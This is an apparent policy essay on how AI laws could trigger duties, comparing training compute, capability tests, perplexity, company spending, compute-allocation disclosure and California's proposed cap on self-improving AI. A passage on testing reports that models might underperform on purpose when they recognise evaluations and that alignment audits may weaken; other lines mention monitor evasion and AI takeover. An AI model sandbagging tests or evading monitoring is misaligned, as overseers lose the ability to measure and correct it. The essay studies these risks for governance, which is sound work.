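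Of the things a search can produce, a trained model is the closest to what the laws were written for, and anyone who has its weights has the capability. The compute used to train the selected model counts toward the threshold, but it is unclear whether the compute used on discarded candidates also counts. The main problem for a threshold is that a search could produce a small model with one dangerous skill from a population in which every model used far less than 10^25 FLOP.

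The other two products can also lead to a new trained model. Novikov and colleagues call it a natural next step to distil what AlphaEvolve achieves into the next generation of base models. Under the European guidelines, the compute used in the search could then count toward the new model's total.

### How much still depends on a covered model

When the base model is covered and its weights are closed, gains outside the weights can still be governed, so a stronger version of the critics' case, that such gains cannot be governed at all, goes too far. A scaffold can do little without a model to run, and the model's provider has legal duties to assess and reduce the model's risks. The provider can also refuse harmful requests or close a customer's account. Google has the same kind of control over AlphaEvolve, which the Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius says is now generally available through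 Google's cloud service.

A good scaffold doesn't remove the advantage of a strong model either. AlphaEvolve found worse matrix-multiplication methods when it used only a small model. On ten programming-contest problems, AIDE²'s final agent scored 1,790 with Gemini 3 Flash, up from 1,536 for the starting agent. With stronger models, the starting and final agents scored between 1,796 and 2,121, according to figures that Xu and colleagues collected. Even the lowest of those scores slightly exceeded the best with Gemini 3 Flash, although the spending limit per problem was $20 for the stronger models and $5 for Gemini 3 Flash. A threshold that covers the strongest models therefore still covers an important part of these systems.

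The search's dependence on an underlying model gives a regulator much less control when capable models are open. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that used open-weight models and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. The same kind of search could run on an open-weight model below the European threshold, and neither the model nor the scaffold would then trigger the presumption of systemic risk.

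Copying then spreads the gain at almost no cost. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers spent $22,000 to find their best agent, but someone who downloads its code doesn't have to repeat the search. They still have to pay for inference, and Zhang and colleagues note that their better agents cost more to run than the starting agent. That extra expense is unlikely to stop anyone who wants the agent for a few valuable tasks.

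The provider of a closed base model can at least test it with the published scaffold and tighten its safeguards. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model with the scaffold on their own machines, and the developer can't take back the copies.

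## Capability tests as the trigger

A better scaffold doesn't change a model's training compute, but it does change how the model performs when tested with that scaffold. A rule could therefore depend on what a system can do. If a system can break into a well-defended company network, the rule would apply whether the ability came from a larger training run, longer reasoning, training on the model's own successful attempts or an evolved scaffold.

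A capability-test trigger avoids most disputes about how to count compute. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether to include discarded rollouts in the total, or how much of a teacher model's compute to count toward a model distilled from it. No one has to lower the trigger each time better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same ability.

Compute thresholds and capability thresholds can cover different models, as two older models show. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold, while DeepSeek trained R1 with about a third of the threshold. Epoch AI scores R1 at 139 and the Llama model at 128 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The compute threshold therefore covers only the weaker Llama model, while a capability threshold of 135 on the index would cover only R1.

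The EU AI Act allows for capability tests as a trigger because its Annex XIII criteria include benchmark results, but the criteria don't name a test or a score.

### Four measures of capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how often a system succeeds at a task that would be alarming in the real world, such as breaking into a simulated network. This comes closest to what regulators care about. But a rule has to turn the success rate into a yes or no, which is unreliable with few runs. If the rule covers any system that succeeds at least once in ten runs, a system with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of falling outside it.

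A combined index puts results from many tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A statistical fit finds the values that best match all the known scores at once. Not every model has to take every benchmark, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a note on the method, explains. Epoch AI also combines capability scores with data on training compute to estimate how much progress comes from better software, which could help a regulator decide how far to lower a compute threshold.

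The index is too imprecise for a sharp legal threshold. Among models released up to December 2025, only Gemini 3 Pro was clearly above 150. Seven others, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had confidence intervals that included 150, so a regulator couldn't have determined whether they exceeded a threshold set there.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, tests the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The curve has the form

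P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and a horizon of 10 hours, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person 2.5 hours.

METR's original paper on the measure, by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025), gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, the abilities that matter for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

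A regulator might want a reliability higher than 50%, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Even the 80% horizon isn't fully separate from the 50% horizon, because both come from a curve with only two parameters. METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on tasks it rarely completes.

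Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log q(token | earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all T tokens. A perplexity of 2 means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that lower perplexity doesn't always mean greater accuracy. Suppose two models predict a series of yes-or-no answers. One always gives the right answer a probability of 51%, so its preferred answer is always right, and its perplexity is 1.96. The other gives the right answer a probability of 99% in nine cases out of ten and 40% in the tenth. It gets a tenth of the answers wrong, but its perplexity is much lower, at 1.11, because it gives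 the right answer such a high probability in the other cases.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict text, and that later techniques mostly harness it. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called for agreed limits too. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), their essay names no outside body to check compliance.

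These would be voluntary limits on development, but a law could use the same measure as a trigger. OpenAI tests its models on a collection of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before.

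Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to train. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to compute alone for this reason. A perplexity threshold could cover an efficient model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models were.

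Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises: loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or format the test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

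Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models support the first objection:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI's public index gives similar scores to Anthropic's, with o1 at 142, o3 at 147 and GPT-4.5 at 137, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's index. According to Epoch AI, the best public score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so the gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals roughly a year of progress.

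Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z zero probability, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it looks useless. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate design choices, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

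Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models have the same total loss of 1,200 on a passage, but one splits it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, and support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider agreement.

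For search, perplexity has a more basic problem that a shared test set wouldn't fix. To compute it, a developer gives the model a fixed text and records the probability the model assigns to each next token. The model doesn't attempt a task, so there is nothing to search for. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has the same pretraining loss whether it later answers a question directly or at its highest reasoning effort, and 10,000 copies of a model have the same loss as one. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that written-out reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. Search can lower the loss only if a developer pretrains a new model on the results and those results help it predict the test text.

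Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, his post also raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

### One model on both sides of a line

Scores on tests that set a task change with the amount of search, which causes the main difficulty with a capability trigger. For example, a rule with a threshold of 20% on the Apex mathematics problems would exempt V4-Pro when it answers directly (0.4%) but cover it at its highest reasoning effort (38.3%).

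The number of tries and the scaffold matter in the same way. Suppose a rule covers any system that solves at least 20 of 100 vulnerability-finding tasks. On each try, a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 10 easy tasks and a 2% chance of solving each of 40 harder ones, and it never solves the other 50. A developer then builds a scaffold that raises the 2% to 5%. The table shows the expected share of tasks the model solves at least once, assuming independent tries.

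| Tries per task | Original scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 17.3% | 26.0% |
| 100 | 44.7% | 49.8% |

All six results come from the same weights. With either scaffold, the model stays below the capability threshold when given one try and exceeds it when given 100. With ten tries, the result depends on the scaffold.

Time horizons can move even more. If β = 1 and every try is independent, ten tries and a reliable verifier raise a 10-hour horizon to about 139 hours. The real gain would be smaller, because a model fails some tasks however often it tries. Index scores also depend on settings. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with a 64,000-token reasoning allowance, so the score may not reflect everything the model could do with a longer search.

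### What a rule would have to specify

Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call, and run dangerous-capability tests at that budget. This would prevent a company from testing V4-Pro at low effort and selling it at high effort. But a per-call budget doesn't limit how many calls a customer can make. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search used about 340,000 times as many output tokens as V4-Pro's highest setting allows. For open-weight models, where the developer doesn't control the settings, Caparelli Piochi suggests only that the developer disclose the budget in the model's documentation.

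A regulator could instead base the budget on what a determined attacker might spend, such as $10,000 per attempt. A dollar budget buys more search as prices fall, so the test stays current without a change in the law. A token budget is easier to reproduce but doesn't account for large models doing more computation per token than small ones.

The rule must also specify which tools the system may use and who chooses the scaffold. A standard scaffold makes results comparable but can understate what a model can do. GLM-5, for example, gained 23 points from a scaffold that researchers had evolved with another model. Testing with the best public scaffold would be more realistic, but the regulator would have to keep track of which one is best.

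A test's result also depends on the number of tries allowed and what counts as success. Passing a model that succeeds at least once in 100 tries assumes that a user can recognise the try that worked. That assumption is reasonable for a break-in but less so for technical advice that a layperson can't check.

Finally, test results should expire, because scaffolds improve and inference gets cheaper while the weights stay the same. A complete rule might cover any system that compromises a specified network in at least two of 20 runs, given command-line access, the best public scaffold and up to $10,000 of inference per run. It would also require a new test every six months. Its weakness is that companies would lack legal certainty, since a company could acquire new duties without changing its model if someone else published a better scaffold.

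### Late, worn-out and unreliable results

A developer can estimate compute before training but can test the finished model only afterward. Erben and colleagues therefore consider training compute the best available proxy before deployment. Developers can get some results earlier by testing saved versions of a model during a long run, and Kaplan notes that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Neither method would predict what a new scaffold will add later.

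The timing of the test also matters. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. If the law required tests only before release, a company could run long searches with such a model for months before anyone had to test it.

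Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that it had to build longer tasks because most of those behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less. According to an essay reposted by 53AI, Claude Mythos Preview later reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Developers can also train for a test. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks fell within one important range of lengths, so one or two extra successes there could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

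Saturated tests and inflated scores are less of a problem for a trigger than for a measure of progress. A trigger only has to show whether a system is above one level, and a test can still do that when every new model passes it. If a high score brings extra duties, developers also have little reason to inflate their scores and more reason to score low.

A model might score low on purpose if it recognises the test. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations and today's main methods of auditing their alignment to become less effective. Evaluators can briefly train the model on similar tasks to draw out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues suggest this for cases where a company has obscured a model's abilities. Even then, a failed test could mean only that the model held back or that the search was too short.

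### Cost and outside checks

The full test in the example above would cost up to $200,000 in inference for a single task, excluding staff costs. Testing every new model on dozens of tasks would be expensive, and repeating the tests every six months even more so. The table compares the four measures with training compute. The last three columns show whether each measure responds to gains from each kind of search.

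| Measure | When known | Cost | Outside verification | Inference-time search | Self-generated data | Population-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | After training, or on saved versions during it | High, and rises with the search budget | Possible with access to the system | Yes, up to the budget tested | Yes | Yes, if the test includes its products |
| Combined index | After several benchmark runs | Low if scores already exist | Good for public models | Partly, at the settings used | Yes | Only with the evolved scaffold or model |
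| Time horizon | After training | High, because people must do the tasks too | Possible with access to the model and tasks | Partly, within the runs allowed | Yes | Only with the evolved scaffold or model |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Low | Needs the base model and a shared private text | No | Only if used in pretraining | Not for scaffolds |
| Training compute | Estimated before training | Low | Possible from hardware records | No | Partly, depending on what the law counts | Not for scaffolds |

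Limited access makes outside verification difficult in practice. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A law could give a regulator more access, but the regulator would still need people able to run the tests. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem even for the existing law, which doesn't use capability tests as its trigger.

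To reduce the cost, a regulator could calculate an index score for every model and run long searches only on those near the cutoff. That would work for general-purpose models, whose abilities tend to rise together. But it could miss a small model trained only to find software vulnerabilities, which might score poorly on most of the index and so never be given the long search that would reveal its ability.

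## Total compute, spending and company size as the trigger

A regulator that can't test every model at length could track chips and spending instead. Search uses both even when it doesn't change a model's weights, so the regulator could keep tracking them after training ends. It could count inference toward a model's total compute, limit how much compute one customer uses, regulate whole companies above a certain size, or restrict how a company divides its chips between research and serving customers.

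Resource triggers also avoid a bad incentive. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that if dangerous abilities bring a developer under the law, developers have a reason not to look for them. A spending trigger avoids this problem because a company will almost certainly know what it spends on chips, whether or not it tests for those abilities.

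### Adding inference to the total

The simplest change would be to count all the compute a model uses, both in training and afterwards. Suppose a popular service processes 10^13 tokens a day with a model of 100 billion active parameters:

10^13 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token = 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day

Inference alone would take this model past the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in five days and past California's threshold of 10^26 in fifty days. A model a tenth of the size with the same traffic would pass the European threshold in fifty days. Any model that enough people use would eventually cross either threshold, however weak it is, so total compute would mostly measure popularity.

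A single intense search, by contrast, adds little to a company's total compute. OpenAI's 10,000-agent search used an estimated 3 × 10^22 FLOP, equal to about 22 minutes of this service's traffic. If a company ran the same search with an unreleased model trained on 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 9.03 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the European threshold. Raising the threshold to allow ordinary use would put the search even further below it.

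Counting inference compute per month instead of over a model's whole life would stop old models from gradually crossing the threshold, but the models that crossed it would still mostly be popular ones. For open-weight models, nobody could calculate either the monthly or the lifetime figure, because the developer has no record of what other people run on their own machines.

Lawmakers may have to count some inference compute anyway. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a model that keeps learning after release, so running it also trains it. If the law counted all of that compute, the threshold would no longer separate strong models from weak ones. They ask whether a definition could instead reflect how densely the weights change during training and during use, but warn that the line between the two may be blurry in practice.

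### Limits per task or per customer

A compute limit on each task would separate searches from ordinary use much better than a limit on total compute does. A legal limit of 10^21 FLOP per task, for example, would let the 100-billion-parameter model write half a million answers of 10,000 tokens each. The 10,000-agent search would use 30 times that much. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search for a better coding agent, at roughly 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, would just exceed the limit, while AlphaEvolve's program-writing, at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, would fall well below it.

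A provider sees individual requests and can't necessarily tell which ones belong to the same task. Ten thousand agents working on one proof may look like ten thousand unrelated customers, especially if they share notes outside the provider's systems. The provider could instead add up each customer's requests, but large customers use a lot of compute without running any open-ended search. A company with 10,000 employees who each use 5 million tokens a day would reach 10^22 FLOP daily, ten times the limit.

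Some dangerous searches also use very little compute. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network cost an estimated $50. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, $50 buys about 3 million tokens, or 7 × 10^17 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the limit. A limit low enough to catch that run would also cover many ordinary businesses.

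A customer can also divide a search among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates cloud billing records as the most immediately available way to monitor compute. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, and none cover a company's own machines.

Monitoring can also reduce customers' privacy, depending on what the provider looks at. Providers already count tokens to bill customers, so a regulator could learn that a customer used an unusual amount without seeing any prompts. But the count doesn't show whether the tokens went into one search or a million unrelated requests. To find out, the provider would have to link requests over time or read them, possibly including requests from hospitals and law firms. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that privacy concerns already make compute monitoring difficult, and more so for inference,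 because individual queries reveal more about users than a training run does.

A provider could reduce the intrusion by waiting until a customer passes the limit, then asking for an explanation before reading any content. With a limit of 10^21 FLOP a day, though, it would be asking many large companies about their normal work.

### Controls where people use the model

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) is the most systematic account of what regulators could require at the point of use. It lists twenty mechanisms and rates how ready each one is, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen could build on technology already in commercial use.

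| Purpose | Rated deployable now | Rated less ready |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Token counts; separate counts for reasoning and cached text; records of the region that served a request; customer identity | Logs of which parts of a model each request activates; energy use per request |
| Verification | Authenticated tool calls; reports of capability tests; records of sources; readable reasoning | Attestation from a secure hardware enclave; cryptographic proof of the computation; hardware certificates for each output |
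| Enforcement | Access controls; output filters; regional restrictions; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; sandboxes for tools; off-switches | None |

Ansari cautions that these ratings describe the technology, not a finished system of regulation. A mechanism counts as deployable if a major provider sells or runs something that could support it, even if outsiders can't check that it works as described. For example, a report of a capability test gives the provider's account of the test, without independent proof. The ratings also involve judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the twenty mechanisms and gave the same rating for five.

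The three mechanisms that would give outsiders the strongest evidence of what a provider ran are among those that are not ready. So a regulator could soon require providers to count and limit inference, but would largely have to trust their records.

Separate counts of reasoning tokens are especially useful for inference-time search, because they show how much of a customer's usage went into reasoning rather than the visible answer. Rate limits could slow a search and give the provider more time to notice it, but they wouldn't stop the customer from getting the result. A customer limited to 10 million output tokens a minute would need nine days to match OpenAI's 10,000-agent search, which took less than four.

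These controls work best when one company provides a closed model and another searches with it. They are weaker when a developer searches with its own model, because the developer monitors itself. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no provider can apply them, and Ansari treats such local use as a limit on what the ratings cover.

### The company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers. (Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the US Office of Science and Technology Policy.) They argue that the individual model is a poor unit for regulation because a system's abilities increasingly come from its scaffold and the compute used to run it. They question whether a system of dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel is less dangerous than one large model just because each small one took less compute to train. Regulators wouldn't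 need to settle that question if the law covered the whole company.

One argument for supervising AI companies rests on a comparison with banking. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky, so American regulators often supervise the whole bank. Drugs change much less after they ship, so regulators approve them one at a time. On this view, AI models are closer to financial products, because a developer can make the same weights far more capable by finding a better way to search with them. Supervising the company would also cover dangers outside any model, such as theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

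Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They expect this kind of trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models.

A $1 billion spending test would miss some large models. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, that sum would pay for about 140 training runs at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a company could train a model well above the threshold and still spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for combined triggers, such as covering the whole company once it has trained one model with 10^26 operations. Training compute would still trigger the law, but the duties would apply to everything the company does, including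 search.

Revenue is easier to check than research spending but less relevant. SB 53 uses a revenue test only to narrow the group of developers already selected by training compute, and the California Assembly analysis explains the test as a way to spare small start-ups. Revenue alone would be a bad trigger because a laboratory with no products might spend $2 billion a year on research and earn nothing, while a supermarket chain can earn billions without doing any AI research.

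A trigger based on research spending would miss companies that run long searches with someone else's model, because the sample definition covers work "intended to develop or train" advanced models. A drug company that spent $2 billion a year on such searches, but developed no model itself, would fall outside the definition even though it might be doing more search than some AI developers. A test based on all spending on AI compute would include it.

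Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies regularly disclose major new capabilities in any system they are training, storing or deploying. A company might also have to report a major decision likely to increase capability substantially, whether it involves a new model, a change to an old one or a new system around it. The company could then have to report an evolved scaffold without anyone having to decide whether the scaffold makes the model a new one.

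A company might try to avoid the trigger by spreading its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. They also expect such attempts to be obvious, since few companies are at the frontier.

### The small company with an open-weight model

Company size is a much weaker guide when strong models are free to download. A firm with 20 employees could take an open-weight model, spend $22,000 evolving a scaffold for it, and run 100 searches for software vulnerabilities at $10,000 each. Its total spending of about $1 million would be 0.1% of the sample spending threshold. A threshold low enough to cover this firm would also cover a vast number of harmless ones, and the firm could still run a single search for about 1% of that total.

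Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, and acknowledge that they have no very good answer for regulating those models. If only a manageable number of firms had a particular ability, a second set of company rules might work. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use strong models. They think such restrictions would endanger personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They are more confident about spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

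They defend company rules on the grounds that the largest developers will still pose distinctive risks, and that the public needs to learn about the most advanced systems first. This is persuasive as long as new abilities appear in large companies before small ones. That order seems likely for abilities that need the strongest base model, but less likely for abilities that come from a clever search method anyone can try on a public model.

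### How a company divides its compute

A company's total spending doesn't show whether its chips are answering customers or building the next model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. Their proposal, published in November by the AI Futures Project, has three steps for disclosure:

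1. The company logs every workload, with details such as the user, the type of chip, the hours used and whether the output feeds into training.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and classifies each workload by whether it improves AI capabilities.
3. It publishes the share of compute in each category.

In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19% after the change, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on more durable rules.

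This system handles self-generated data better than the current laws do. Larsen and Dean count generating and filtering data as capabilities work, so the compute used to check a model's proofs would count along with the compute used to write them. Reinforcement learning rollouts fall under internal inference. Answers to customers that the company later trains on get their own category, which settles a question that the European guidelines leave open. The auditor adds up the company's chip-hours rather than tracing the history of any one model, so there is no need to decide which model inherits which compute.

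If a population-based search improved the company's AI systems, all of it would count as capabilities work, including the candidates it discarded. But a cap on the share of compute spent on capabilities work would hardly restrict a cheap search. The search that produced the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent cost $22,000, which is about 0.002% of a $1 billion compute budget.

A long search with a frozen model is harder to classify. If a company uses 10,000 agents to prove a theorem and doesn't use the proof to improve its models, the search seems to be internal inference without a capabilities purpose, so the cap wouldn't limit it. If a customer runs the same search, it counts as serving customers, which the proposal is meant to expand. Larsen and Dean admit there are many edge cases. They think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with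 compute from the other categories.

An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), sets minimums instead of a cap. It suggests reserving perhaps 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, so that auditors wouldn't have to judge what counts as safety work. A company would be less likely to disguise capabilities research as safety work if its competitors could read the research.

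IFP, an American think tank, would have regulators first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, then encourage companies to move resources elsewhere only if that research crossed a threshold. Companies would be less likely to move resources needlessly, but someone would have to measure the automation accurately and in time.

### California's cap on self-improvement

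California's November report recommended capping recursive self-improvement, and a bill to do so followed within weeks. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, the first day of the legislative session, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. The announcement on Becker's website is dated 4 December.

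According to Focal News, the bill would cap the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to AI systems that build more capable successors. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Each month, the companies would publish how much compute they used for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

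A company can meet a cap on the share of its compute used for capabilities research by growing. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that wanted to cut that share from 64% to 19% could keep all its research chips if its total compute grew 3.4 times. A large company at the cap could also do more research than a small one without any limit, since 15% of a million chips is 150,000, more than all the chips of a company with 100,000. Quarterly reviews would let the state lower the cap as companies grow, but an absolute limit in chip-hours would address the problem more directly.

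How much search the bill would cover depends on what counts as self-improvement. A model that writes training data for its replacement is an obvious candidate, but one that evolves a better scaffold for itself is less obvious, because the system improves while the model stays the same. If the law adopted the phrase "without human input" from the Governor of California's definition, a company might avoid the cap by having an employee approve each step. Larsen and Dean's broader category, which includes any work that improves capabilities, would make the cap harder to avoid this way.

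Other lawmakers want to go further than a cap. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a package introduced the same Monday would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill in Congress to ban it until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Under a complete ban, regulators would not have to measure shares, but they would still need a definition that separates self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI to write code.

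### Who would check

The table shows which of the three kinds of search each trigger would catch, and who could verify it. The entry for California's cap is based on Focal News' description of the bill.

| Trigger | Inference-time search | Self-generated data | Population-based search | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total including inference | Counted, but tiny beside ordinary use | Counted toward the model that generates it | Calls to the model counted, but also tiny | The provider, and nobody for open weights |
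| Limit per customer | Only large searches through a provider | Generating it, but not training on it | Calls to the model, but not the evolved scaffold | Cloud and model providers, from billing records |
| Company spending | Yes, inside covered companies | Yes, inside covered companies | Yes, inside covered companies | Financial auditors |
| Compute disclosure and reallocation | Disclosed, but capped only if it improves AI | Yes | Yes, if it improves AI | Auditors with access to workload logs |
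| California's cap on self-improvement | Only if it helps build a successor | Probably | Unclear for scaffolds | Independent evaluators |

Financial audits are the most familiar of these checks, though auditors would need to learn which expenses count as AI research. Compute disclosures need much deeper access than audits do. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development depends on these disclosures, even a rule that never mentions compute. For example, a company legally required to wait before using a new model in its research could break the rule by running the model on chips that nobody was watching.

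Even a good audit would leave a margin of error. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15% could really be using 21%. For a company with a million H100 chips, the unreported 6% would be 60,000 chips. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about four days at the 50% utilisation in the European Commission's example.

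Hardware could eventually provide a better check on the compute that companies report. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari finds that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on companies to report their own compute, with no independent technical way to confirm it. Software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud environments. That would help find undeclared training runs, but it wouldn't show what a search was for. Meters built into chips could count operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

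California is instead starting with assessors and auditors. According to the governor's office, the state recently enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The Becker bill would have such organisations carry out monthly evaluations at the leading laboratories, but Becker says their cost is still being worked out.
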